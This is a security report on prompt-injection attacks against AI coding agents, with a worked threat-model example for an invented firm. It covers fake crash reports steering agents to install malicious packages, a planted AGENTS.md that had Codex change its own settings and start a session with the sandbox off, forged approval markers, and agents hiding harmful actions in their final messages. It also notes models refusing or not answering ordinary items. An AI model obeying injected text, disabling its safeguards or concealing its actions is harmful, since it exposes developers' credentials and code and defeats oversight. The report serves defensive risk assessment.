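Tenet Security's "agentjacking" attack, published in June 2026, uses a false error report and doesn't need a repository. The attacker sends the report to Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from live websites and applications. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can send reports, and anyone can copy that key to send a false one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the attack begins when a developer asks an agent to fix unresolved errors. The agent fetches the errors through Sentry's MCP server, including the false report, which has a section formatted like Sentry's own advice on how to resolve the problem. The advice is to run a diagnostic package, which the attacker has published on npm. The package runs with the developer's full privileges.

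The test ran code on other companies' machines, though accounts of its scale differ. Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's package, one of them a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts more than 100 agents in controlled testing, at organisations of many sizes, which is a smaller claim than 100 separate organisations. Tenet sells protection for AI agents.

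Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. By Tenet's account, which Forkast (2026) reports, Sentry acknowledged the findings the same day but declined to fix the root cause, saying the problem was impossible to defend against ("technically not defensible"). Sentry did add a filter for the particular text Tenet had used, but an attacker could get past it by rewording the report. Sentry's position has some basis, because a service that collects errors from strangers' browsers has to accept text from strangers. Tenet also tried instructing the agents to disregard untrusted data, but they ran the package anyway.

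On 3 June the document software company Nutrient found a Sentry alert that recommended a diagnostic package with a name one letter different from Sentry's real one. Nutrient's *Emerging threats* (2026) describes labels on the alert that were worded like permissions for an AI agent, including one that gave the agent permission to run the necessary command. The engineer, who was already suspicious, asked a coding agent to investigate. The agent identified the package as a probable imitation and refused to run it. Nutrient's security team analyzed the package and found that it would have sent out every environment variable on the machine and then falsely reported that there were no problems.

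It is unclear who sent the alert. The package labeled its outgoing traffic as responsible disclosure by Tenet, and Nutrient thought the label was a disguise. But the alert appeared on the day Tenet contacted Sentry, six days before Tenet published, and its wording closely resembled Tenet's test. It may have been part of that test, and if so it should be counted as a demonstration. Whoever sent it, the model's refusal worked here but failed elsewhere against much the same text.

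#### A planted instruction file

Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, reported in October 2026 that it had found a planted AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), most of the file read like routine engineering guidelines, but a section near the end directed the agent to install an npm package that other security firms had already linked to a malware campaign. Forever says it blocked the installation before any code ran.

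A web page can save a file to Downloads without a click in several common browsers, and an agent that starts in that folder will load an AGENTS.md it finds there as guidance from the owner. Forever reproduced this route in a demonstration but could not establish how the file in the real attempt reached the customer. The likely damage is also uncertain, because the malware campaign targets Windows while the planted file used a macOS program to start the installation.

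When Forever tested the file's instructions on an isolated machine, Codex carried them out in more than 90 per cent of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. The file had Codex add a new tool server to its own settings, and starting that server triggered the installation. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so the server would have started again in later sessions in any folder. Forever also wrote its own CLAUDE.md to redirect Claude Code's traffic to Forever's server, which exposed a login token in about half of the tests. By 26 October npm had replaced the malicious package with a placeholder.

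### The permission that would have stopped each attack

Reading untrusted text is the only element common to every case, and in most of them the business could not have removed it without giving up the task. For example, an agent that sorts issues has to read them. The table instead lists a permission the agent could have done without, and what an attacker might still have achieved without that permission.

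| Case | Demonstration or intrusion | Permission to remove | What would remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control, against Claude | Demonstration | Running commands | A misleading security review |
| GitLost | Demonstration | Reading private repositories | A misleading public comment |
| Cline release | Intrusion; injection likely but unconfirmed | Running commands | Wrong labels or comments on issues |
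| 0DIN's repository | Demonstration | Connecting to unapproved addresses | Damage to files within the agent's reach |
| Agentjacking | Demonstration that reached live companies | Downloading and running new packages | A wrong diagnosis or a bad code change |
| Planted AGENTS.md | Real attempt, blocked | Changing the harness's own settings | Changes to files in the open folder |

Removing credentials from the agent's environment would have only partly addressed Comment and Control, because the agent needed at least one credential to reach its model. Taking away the agent's ability to run commands would have been better, since a reviewer can read a proposed change without running anything. The same applies to Cline's issue sorter. However, if the February intruder obtained the npm token some other way, deleting the right token would have prevented the release, but limiting the agent would not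 have.

Blocking unapproved network connections would have stopped 0DIN's attack at either of two points, when the script fetched its instructions or when the remote shell connected. It would not have stopped GitLost, in which the private code left through GitHub itself. A business that relies mainly on network restrictions therefore also has to treat comments, commits and pull requests as outbound channels.

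Agentjacking is harder to prevent without disrupting ordinary work, because installing packages is a normal part of programming. But an agent that investigates errors seldom needs a package the project doesn't already use, so a business could block the installation of new packages for this task and allow it for others.

A ban on installing packages might not have worked against the planted AGENTS.md. The file was written so that the installation would happen outside Codex's control, and it also contained an instruction for Codex to start a second session with approvals and the sandbox switched off. Protecting the settings file would have stopped the attack only if the protection also covered any session the agent started itself.

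## How often attacks are attempted and how often they succeed

Researchers and journalists publish striking cases, so a list of known attacks is a poor guide to how common attacks are. A risk model needs separate numbers for attempts and for the share that succeed. Measurements from 2026 suggest that attempts are rare and that recent models resist most of them. Both numbers look much higher for a business that a capable attacker has targeted.

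### Attacks found on GitHub

The best count of attempts comes from Nakibly and Babo, who searched 142.7 million public GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. Two thirds of these came from a collection of every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and went back to August 2025.

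About 4.9 million items (3.4 per cent) contained hidden text, not counting the routine markers that bots leave. A fast language model flagged 34,448 of these as possible injections, and a stronger model kept 13,141. Sixty per cent of those contained only text from the repository's own templates and were dropped. Reviewers read the remaining 5,251 one by one and discarded false alarms, owners' tests of their own agents, openly labelled security tests, attacks on workflows with no AI agent, and markers that no AI agent reads. This left 2,281 findings, or 16 per million of all items.

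Only 43 of the findings were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack only if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's or project's interests. Most of the other findings were notes that projects leave for their own agents.

The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks, but the manual review found that only 32 of them were. The other 11 real attacks were in a different category. Nakibly and Babo also searched a month of data for 3,721 suspicious phrases. Of the 123 matches, 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English or developers discussing security. A business that scans its own issues for injections should expect most alarms to be false too.

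The attackers had three kinds of goal:

- 19 attacks tried to steal secrets that the agent could read
- 16 tried to use the agent for a side job
- 8 tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by having it record that an issue had passed screening

One account was responsible for 11 of the 16 side jobs. On one day in June, it filed the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, requiring any agent that took on the work to star, follow and copy the account's projects. Without those 11, theft accounts for 19 of the remaining 32 attacks. Another side job was hidden in a feature request to a small game bot, whose owner has a coding agent build what users ask for. It asked for the requester to secretly receive a million points.

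Nineteen of the 43 attacks (44 per cent) targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic. Nakibly and Babo note that these projects adopted AI agents early and publicly to sort issues and review code. More than half of all 43 attacks addressed a particular agent that the project runs. Nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's workflow files.

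The average rate predicts little for any one business because attackers choose their targets. At one attack per 3.3 million items, a repository that receives 10,000 items a year would be attacked about once every 330 years. Google's Gemini CLI repository received four attacks between March and August 2026. The number of issues a business receives matters less than whether attackers have heard of its project and any outsider can trigger the agent it runs there.

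Some of the attackers were probably security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that testers use to prove that a command ran, and several of the targeted projects pay rewards for reported flaws. The attackers' accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack, so they were not mostly throwaway accounts. Nakibly and Babo count the six probes as attacks because the testing services can receive real secrets. Their count of 43 attacks may therefore overstate criminal activity in the places they searched.

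An attack can also remain a threat after the day someone posts it. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online with their hidden text intact. Eight were gone, but seven of those were the account's own side-job issues, which it had removed itself. Of the attacked projects, only Microsoft's Wassette had deleted an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but an agent can still read the text of a closed issue when it searches old issues for duplicates or background.

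### What the GitHub count leaves out

The true number of attacks on GitHub is higher, because Nakibly and Babo counted only text that a human reader cannot see. Several of the best-known attacks used visible text. Their census would have missed a pull request title like the one used against Anthropic's security reviewer, and an issue title of the kind that could have started the Cline intrusion. They also did not search commit messages, source code or instruction files, although instruction files were the most effective route in *GitInject*'s live tests. The census also excludes attacks outside GitHub, such as false error reports sent through Sentry.

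Coverage of comments was thin because they came only from GH Archive, which by August 2026 held about 2 per cent of the issues that the complete collection recorded. The two classifying models will also have missed some injections, and manual review could not recover those. Outsiders cannot count attacks in a company's private repositories.

Attacks seem to be less common in READMEs. Among the two million most-starred repositories, Nakibly and Babo found four with an attack in the README. These contained two different attacks, each in an original repository and a renamed copy. One urged agents to buy a cryptocurrency token, and the other told them to carry out a long download and training job without asking the user to confirm it. A further 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories contained no attacks. These low counts make sense, since a project's maintainers write its README and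 have little reason to attack their own users. The counts do not cover instructions in plain sight, such as the setup notes in 0DIN's demonstration.

Hidden text for agents is becoming more common, but attacks are not clearly increasing. Between June and September 2026, the rate of findings rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests, mainly because more projects were using hidden text to coordinate their own agents. There were 15, 5, 8 and 4 attacks in those four months, and the June figure includes the 11 issues from one account. These counts are too small to tell whether attacks are rising or falling.

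### Injections on the open web

Coding agents also read web pages, where injections are about as common but mostly have other purposes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 collection by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, checked the matches partly by hand, and confirmed 12,075 injections, about 10 per million addresses. Nakibly and Babo quote 13 per million for the same study, but that figure includes another 3,312 injections from two search services outside the 1.2 billion addresses.

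The web rate is close to GitHub's 16 per million, but Nakibly and Babo counted hidden text in any wording, while Khodayari and colleagues counted known phrases, whether hidden or visible. Comparing the purposes of the injections is more useful. Website operators wrote 78 per cent of the web injections, mostly to interfere with programs that collect their content. They typically told a bot to output random numbers, forbade it to reuse personal information, or asked for an odd reply that would reveal it as a bot.

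Of the 15,387 injections from all sources, only 13 asked for secrets or a system's hidden instructions, and another 157 tried to trigger a command, such as deleting a database. A coding agent that looks something up on the web is therefore far more likely to encounter text that could spoil its answer than text that tries to extract secrets or trigger a command.

The method would miss injections in other languages or in disguised wording. A malicious site could also serve a harmless page to Common Crawl and show its injection only to AI agents, which an attacker targeting coding agents has good reason to do. The situation may also have changed since October 2025. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found that malicious injections rose 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

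### Replaying the GitHub attacks

Nakibly and Babo did not observe whether any of the 43 attacks worked on its target, so they replayed the attacks against five models to find out whether they could work. Each model played the kind of agent the attack was aimed at, such as an issue sorter or a code reviewer. It received the item's title and full text, and could request four tools, including one for running commands. The tools were fake and only recorded the requests. Each model also processed a copy of the item without the hidden text, so the researchers could tell which actions the hidden text caused.

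Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra carried out none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out eight (19 per cent), one of them only in part. These were four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of the eight successes were against issue-sorting agents. This is worrying because businesses would naturally choose a small, cheap model for a job that runs on every new issue.

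The models sometimes resisted an attack but did not finish the work. Opus returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet returned none for 16. The hidden text did not cause some of these refusals, since Opus also refused six of the copies without it and Sonnet refused four. Even so, an outsider who cannot control an agent may be able to stop it from handling an issue.

These results are encouraging for larger models, but no successes in 43 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 8 per cent. Each model gave only one response, so the researchers could judge longer attacks only by their first step. They also wrote their own approximations of the projects' prompts. Most importantly, nobody changed an attack after it failed.

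### Attackers who revise their attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and revises the attack until it works or the attacker gives up. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. They got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, using automated searches and a contest with over 500 human participants. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

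Two of the defences try to keep the model on the user's task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Prewritten attacks from a standard test succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search that revised its attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also tested each defence alone, and a business with several layers of protection would be harder to attack.

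Maloyan and Namiot conclude from their January 2026 review of 78 studies that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85 per cent of the time against the best defences. The review's success rates come mainly from three sources, including work by Nasr and colleagues, and the reviewers did not repeat any experiments. Their table of six defences gives rates from 78 to 93 per cent, with two below 85. The figures show that filters fail against a determined attacker, but a business should not use 85 per cent as the chance that an ordinary malicious issue will take over its coding agent.

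Success rates were much lower in a public competition, even though its participants could also see how the agent responded and revise their attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. Rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on coding tasks succeeded 2.51 per cent of the time on average, less often than attacks on the other two types of task.

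Much of the gap between 3 per cent and 90 per cent comes from what the researchers counted. In the competition, every failed attempt lowered the success rate. Nasr and colleagues measured the attacks that a search produced, and the search could discard many failures first. An attacker who needs only one success can tolerate a low success rate per attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the competition, yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios they tried against it.

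Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But the scoring lowered the rates, because in nearly every scenario an attack counted only if the agent's final message also concealed what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. For an automated pipeline where nobody reads the final message, the relevant figure is the 16 per cent.

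The competition also showed that attackers can reuse successful attacks. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time when the organisers tried them on other models. Attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. An attacker who does not know which model a business uses would therefore do well to develop an attack against the most resistant model available.

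### What AI developers report

AI developers publish their own injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and these results have improved quickly. Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's June card that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09 per cent against the earlier Opus 4.8. In the same month, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. The Decoder reports that attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0 per cent success rate on that test after 15 attempts, compared with 2.6 per cent for Mythos 5 and 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

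OpenAI's figures for indirect injection come from a different set of tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that these attacks succeeded on average 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. Attacks that a user typed directly succeeded only about 0.05 per cent of the time against Sol, so a low success rate for direct attacks does not mean that the risk from documents is equally low.

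Google's models have also improved in outside tests. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, which worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the gap arises because some of the attacks had been developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. *GitInject* found that a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still followed malicious instruction files.

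All these models now have successors, and the exact figures will soon be out of date. A more lasting problem is that one test's ranking may not hold in another. Luna was the most resistant of the three OpenAI models in the company's own tests, but it was the only model to obey the attacks from GitHub. A business relying on the system card could therefore have chosen Luna to sort issues, the job it failed at in the replay.

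### From one attempt to many

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. So the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The table shows other combinations. The 0.5 per cent row matches the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, and the 2.5 per cent row is close to the average for coding tasks.

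| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 92% | 99% |

Businesses therefore need to know what a published percentage measures. If 0.41 per cent is the chance that each attempt succeeds, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56 per cent of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeded, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is only 0.41 per cent, less than a hundredth of the first figure.

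Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 79 per cent after eight. This is probably because the 17.8 per cent average combines easy targets with others on which attacks almost never succeed, and repeating attempts on the hard ones achieves little.

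This effect can be large. If each of 100 businesses has a 1 per cent chance of falling to any given attempt, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attempts on the same business will succeed. If instead one business always falls and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1 per cent, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen business have only a 1 per cent chance of any success. *GitInject*'s results on GitHub looked more like the second case. Repeated runs of the same attack always gave the same result, so resending a failed text would probably not have helped the attacker.

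An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts than on earlier ones. Much of this learning can happen where the business cannot see it. Many projects publish their workflow files, and anyone can pay to use the same model, so an attacker can build a copy of the agent and practise on it. The business might then see only one attempt, using the attack that worked on the copy. Limiting how many issues an outsider can file would not help against this, and an absence of attacks in the logs is not good evidence that nobody is trying.

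### How the task and the harness change the result

The same model can be much more vulnerable in one setting than in another. In VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts failed in a limited coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface, an attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt in more than three quarters of cases.

The success rate also depends on how the harness prepares a document. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had found on the web. The models followed the injection 3.9 per cent of the time when they received plain text, and 1.1 per cent when they received the page's HTML code. The code contains signs that a passage is hidden, which are lost in plain text. But part of the difference arose because a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, mostly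 when a page was too long for the model. Small models that received plain text had the highest rate, 8 per cent. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

The developer's own request can change the risk as well. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted malicious code in copies of 20 real repositories and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary jobs to do in them. An attack succeeded if a planted secret reached the researchers' server. Across 1,920 runs, the success rates were:

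- 45.5 per cent when the developer asked for the tests to be run
- 24.9 per cent when the developer asked for the project to be installed and built
- 14.8 per cent when the developer asked for a new feature
- 8.6 per cent when the developer asked for a bug fix

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the agent treats the files. An agent setting up a project inspects its configuration and sometimes notices something odd, while an agent told to run the tests treats the test files as code to execute. Agents running tests also warned the developer less often. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

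These rates are not comparable with those for injected instructions, because the attack was working code inside the repository. A developer who ran the same tests by hand could have suffered the same theft. The agents were also allowed to do everything without approval. The comparison between tasks is more useful for a threat model. Running an unfamiliar project's tests deserves tighter limits than fixing a bug in it, even though it sounds more routine.

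### Attacks that simulators miss

Many tests of agent security use simulated tools because real ones are slow and risky. *GitInject* compared three simulators with live workflows across 69 combinations of attack and route. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked in the live workflows (71 per cent), while InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14.

The simulators failed because they did not reproduce the machine that runs the job. In a real workflow, GitHub's standard step for copying a repository stored a credential in a settings file, and a model that followed the injection could run a command to read it. The same command returned nothing in the simulation, so the test recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight combinations that failed live, because it did not model the restrictions that blocked them. None of the three simulators was designed to imitate a CI/CD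 pipeline, and fourteen successes is a small sample, but the gap between simulated and live results is large enough to matter to a business that relies on simulations.

Overall accuracy would have hidden that InjecAgent and ToolEmu failed to predict any of the 14 successful attacks. They agreed with the live result in 80 per cent of the 69 cases, compared with 74 per cent for AgentDojo, because they predicted that every attack would fail, and 55 did.

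## Revising the threat model, with a worked example

Attack rates become useful once a business connects them to its own agents and permissions. Marlow, an invented firm with 60 developers, sells appointment-booking software to clinics and stores their records. It also publishes an open-source npm library that clinics build into their own websites. The library's public repository receives 20,000 issues, pull requests and comments a year.

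Marlow uses coding agents in three places. Every developer runs one on a laptop, where it can use the developer's logins to GitHub and the cloud service that hosts the product. This agent also has an MCP server that fetches crash reports. A second agent sorts issues and starts whenever anyone opens an issue or comments on one. It can add labels, post comments and run shell commands, and its job shares a cache with the job that publishes the library. A third agent, in the CI/CD pipeline, reviews every pull request, including those from outsiders. Small changes merge automatically if the tests pass and the agent approves.

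Marlow wrote its threat model before it had any of these agents. The document covers malicious packages, stolen passwords and bugs in the product. It treats public issues as a nuisance, because at the time the worst a stranger's bug report could do was waste a developer's time.

### Assets

The revision begins with what Marlow has to protect:

- the clinics' records
- the private source code
- the published library, which runs on customers' websites
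- credentials, including cloud logins, the npm publishing token and the key that pays for the model
- review verdicts and issue labels
- the budget for running the agents

The last two are new. A review verdict used to be a colleague's opinion, but under the automatic merge rule it can be the last step before code enters the product. Labels also matter if another job acts on them, for example by assigning every issue marked "confirmed" to a coding agent.

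### Where text crosses a trust boundary

The old diagram has one arrow from GitHub to the developers who read issues. The new one has to follow the text for longer.

When a stranger opens an issue, the sorting job starts and the harness copies the title and body into the context, which takes the text across its first trust boundary.

The sorter then posts a summary of the bug as a comment. A week later, a developer asks a laptop agent to fix the bug, and that agent reads the summary. The text has now crossed another boundary, which is easy to miss because the comment comes from Marlow's own account. If the stranger's instructions survived in the summary, they have reached an agent that has much more access and has reason to trust the account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a similar chain, in which other agents come to rely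 on a purchasing agent's output and an attacker who compromises one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments.

The diagram also needs an arrow for the shared cache. The cache holds files rather than instructions, but a command that the sorter runs can change what the publishing job later loads.

A pull request crosses a boundary in two forms. The review job copies the contributor's branch, and the harness loads any instruction file on it as guidance from the project. The agent receives the code and description as material to review. Its verdict crosses another boundary when the merge rule acts on it.

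On a laptop, the agent reads text from packages, web pages and crash reports, and it can respond by running commands with the developer's access. It can also write to its own memory notes. Marlow marks a boundary there too, because the agent could save a sentence from a web page and read it weeks later as its own note.

### Paths from source to outcome

Marlow can now write each path as a source, an agent, a permission and an outcome.

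| Source | Agent | Permission used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public issue | Issue sorter | Running commands in a job with a shared cache | Attacker's code in a published release |
| Public issue | Issue sorter, then a laptop agent | The developer's shell | Stolen cloud login |
| Instruction file in an outsider's pull request | Review agent | Approving changes that merge automatically | Vulnerable code in the library |
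| Crash report | Laptop agent | Installing packages | Stolen cloud login, then clinics' records |
| Web page | Laptop agent | Running commands | Stolen cloud login, then clinics' records |
| Web page | Laptop agent in a later session | Writing memory notes | Altered source code |

A list of attack types, such as "prompt injection" and "data poisoning", would be shorter but less useful. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that designers cannot use such lists to decide where to put a control, because attacks of the same type can need defences in different parts of the system. Chu divides an agent into seven layers, including memory and tools, and offers a proof that a control in one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is nearly true by definition, but it matters for Marlow because a filter on new issues would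 do nothing about an instruction already in an agent's memory notes.

The permission column matters most because Marlow controls it. The firm cannot decide what strangers write and can only indirectly influence how a model responds.

### What STRIDE catches

STRIDE is Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of threat. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* explains that analysts usually break a system into components, find the trust boundaries, and use the checklist to look for threats at each one. Marlow has threats in all six categories.

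| Category | Meaning | Example at Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An outsider types a comment that imitates the firm's own approval marker |
| Tampering | Altering data or code | A command in the sorting job replaces files in the shared cache |
| Repudiation | Acting without leaving reliable evidence of who did it | A command prompted by a web page appears in the log under a developer's name |
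| Information disclosure | Exposing private data | A laptop agent copies private code into a public comment |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | An issue makes the sorter refuse to work or use up its budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A stranger's issue leads the sorter to run a command |

The spoofing example is realistic. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Repudiation also deserves more attention than it might get in an ordinary review. According to the Australian guidance, when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the logs look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice.

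But a team can apply STRIDE carefully and still miss the main threat. Suppose it asks the six questions about an issue sent from GitHub to the sorter. The issue's author owns the account that posted it. Nobody altered the text on the way, and GitHub recorded who wrote it. The issue was already public, it is short, and the author used only the right to open an issue, which everyone has. The team could answer "no" six times and mark the flow as safe.

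Elevation of privilege does cover the outcome of this attack, since a stranger ends up running commands. But nothing in the checklist prompts an analyst to consider that text can act as an instruction, so the analyst has to know that already.

Marlow therefore adds a seventh question wherever text enters a model's context: if the model took this text as an order from us, what could it do? The team can answer it with a method from David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is to assume the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and work out the worst that could happen. For the sorter, that access would give a stranger a command line inside Marlow's build system. The team should ask the same question about text from its own agents, or it will miss the attack path through the sorter's summary.

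The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* finds that STRIDE and five other established methods fall short for agents. It proposes its own method, MAESTRO, which examines each layer of an agent and how the layers interact. A company building a system of many cooperating agents may need MAESTRO. For a firm like Marlow, whose staff already know STRIDE, adding one question to it is easier and covers the paths in the table.

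### Estimating the risk

To decide which path to fix first, Marlow adds up the expected yearly loss over all of them:

expected yearly loss = sum over paths of *n* × *a* × *s* × *h* × *L*

Here *n* is the number of items the agent reads in a year, *a* is the share that carry an attack, *s* is the chance that the agent complies, *h* is the chance that harm follows if it complies, and *L* is the loss if harm occurs. The number of attacks a year is *n* × *a*. Separating *s* from *h* is useful because *s* depends mostly on the model and harness, while *h* depends on permissions and any other obstacles the attacker faces.

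#### The issue sorter

At the average rate in Nakibly and Babo's census, Marlow's 20,000 items would contain about 0.006 attacks a year, or one every 166 years.

Prominent projects can be attacked far more often than average, as Google's Gemini CLI project shows. Its repository received one recorded attack on 7 March 2026, two on 29 July and one on 19 August. Two tried to steal secrets and two tried to forge the sorting agent's verdict, and all four named the agent's real tools or output fields. The census covered about 13 months, so a fair estimate is about four attacks a year. Using only the six months between the first and last attacks would give eight a year, but a period chosen to begin and end with attacks exaggerates the rate. Four a year is more than 600 times the rate for an average project of Marlow's size, and it includes only attacks in hidden text.

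Marlow can estimate the chance of compliance from the replay, in which four of the five models carried out none of the 43 attacks. A model with a true compliance rate of 7 per cent would still carry out none of them about 4 per cent of the time, so Marlow can use 7 per cent as a cautious upper figure. This may be slightly low, because 11 of the 43 attacks were copies of one issue. Counting only the 33 distinct texts raises the upper figure to nearly 9 per cent.

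The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out 8 of the 43 attacks, or 19 per cent. It did worse on the attacks relevant to Marlow's purpose, carrying out 7 of the 17 aimed at issue-sorting agents, or 41 per cent.

The remaining figures are assumptions. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a compromised sorting job leads to a malicious release before anyone notices, and that such a release costs Marlow $2 million in repairs, legal fees and lost customers. Suppose also that every attack is an attempt to cause such a release, which is pessimistic, since some attackers only want a false label.

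| Chance the sorter complies | Basis | Loss a year at 0.006 attacks | Loss a year at 4 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | None in 43, after adding one imaginary success and one failure | $130 | $89,000 |
| 7% | Cautious upper figure for none in 43 | $420 | $280,000 |
| 18.6% | Luna, all attacks | $1,100 | $740,000 |
| 41.2% | Luna, attacks on issue sorters | $2,500 | $1,650,000 |

The last figure is too high as a forecast, because Marlow would presumably shut the job down after the first malicious release. None of the rows allows for an attacker who keeps revising the text until it works.

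The assumed loss could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With 7 per cent compliance, a loss of $200,000 instead of $2 million gives an expected loss of $42 a year at the average attack rate and $28,000 a year for a prominent project. A loss of $20 million gives $4,200 and $2.8 million. Across this range, whether attackers have noticed Marlow matters more than how much a bad release would cost.

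Marlow cannot know its own attack rate, but it can work out what rate would justify a given expense. At 7 per cent compliance, each attack costs $70,000 on average, so a control that costs $5,000 a year and blocks the attack path is worth buying if Marlow expects more than one attack every 14 years. Marlow can judge that more easily than whether the true rate is 0.006 or 4 attacks a year. A repository's popularity is only a rough guide to how likely it is to be attacked. Of the 25 attacked repositories that still existed in November 2026, six had more than 10,000 stars and 12 had fewer than ten.

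#### The other paths

There is much less public data on the other paths. The next table is an example of how to combine them, and most of its inputs are guesses.

| Path | Attacks a year | Agent complies | Harm follows | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue to sorter to release | 0.006 | 7% | 50% | $2 million | $420 |
| Instruction file to review agent to merge | 0.1 | 50% | 5% | $2 million | $5,000 |
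| Crash report to laptop to package | 0.2 | 30% | 50% | $1 million | $30,000 |
| Web page to laptop to command | 0.07 | 4% | 50% | $1 million | $1,400 |

The web row is the best supported of the last three. If 60 developers' agents each open 50 pages a day for 200 days, they read 600,000 pages a year. Khodayari and colleagues found about 10 injections per million addresses in Common Crawl, and at that rate the agents would read about six a year. In the full collection, which also includes injections from two search services, 1.1 per cent asked for secrets or tried to trigger a command. Applying that share to the six injections gives about 0.07 attacks a year. In the researchers' plain-text tests, models followed injections about 4 per cent of the time, but they were summarising a page rather than writing code.

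*GitInject* found that seven of nine models followed malicious instruction files, but the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted them, so 50 per cent is a compromise. Nobody has published a rate that Marlow could use for attacks through instruction files or crash reports, so the frequencies in those rows, once in ten years and once in five years, are assumptions.

The total is about $37,000 a year, and more than 80 per cent of it comes from crash reports, the row with the least evidence. Cutting the assumed loss there to $100,000 would reduce the row to $3,000, below the review agent. If attacks were also ten times rarer, it would drop to $300 and become the smallest of the four. The ranking is provisional, but Marlow can use it to decide which number to investigate next. The firm could search a year of crash reports for text that reads like instructions, which would take one developer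 a few days.

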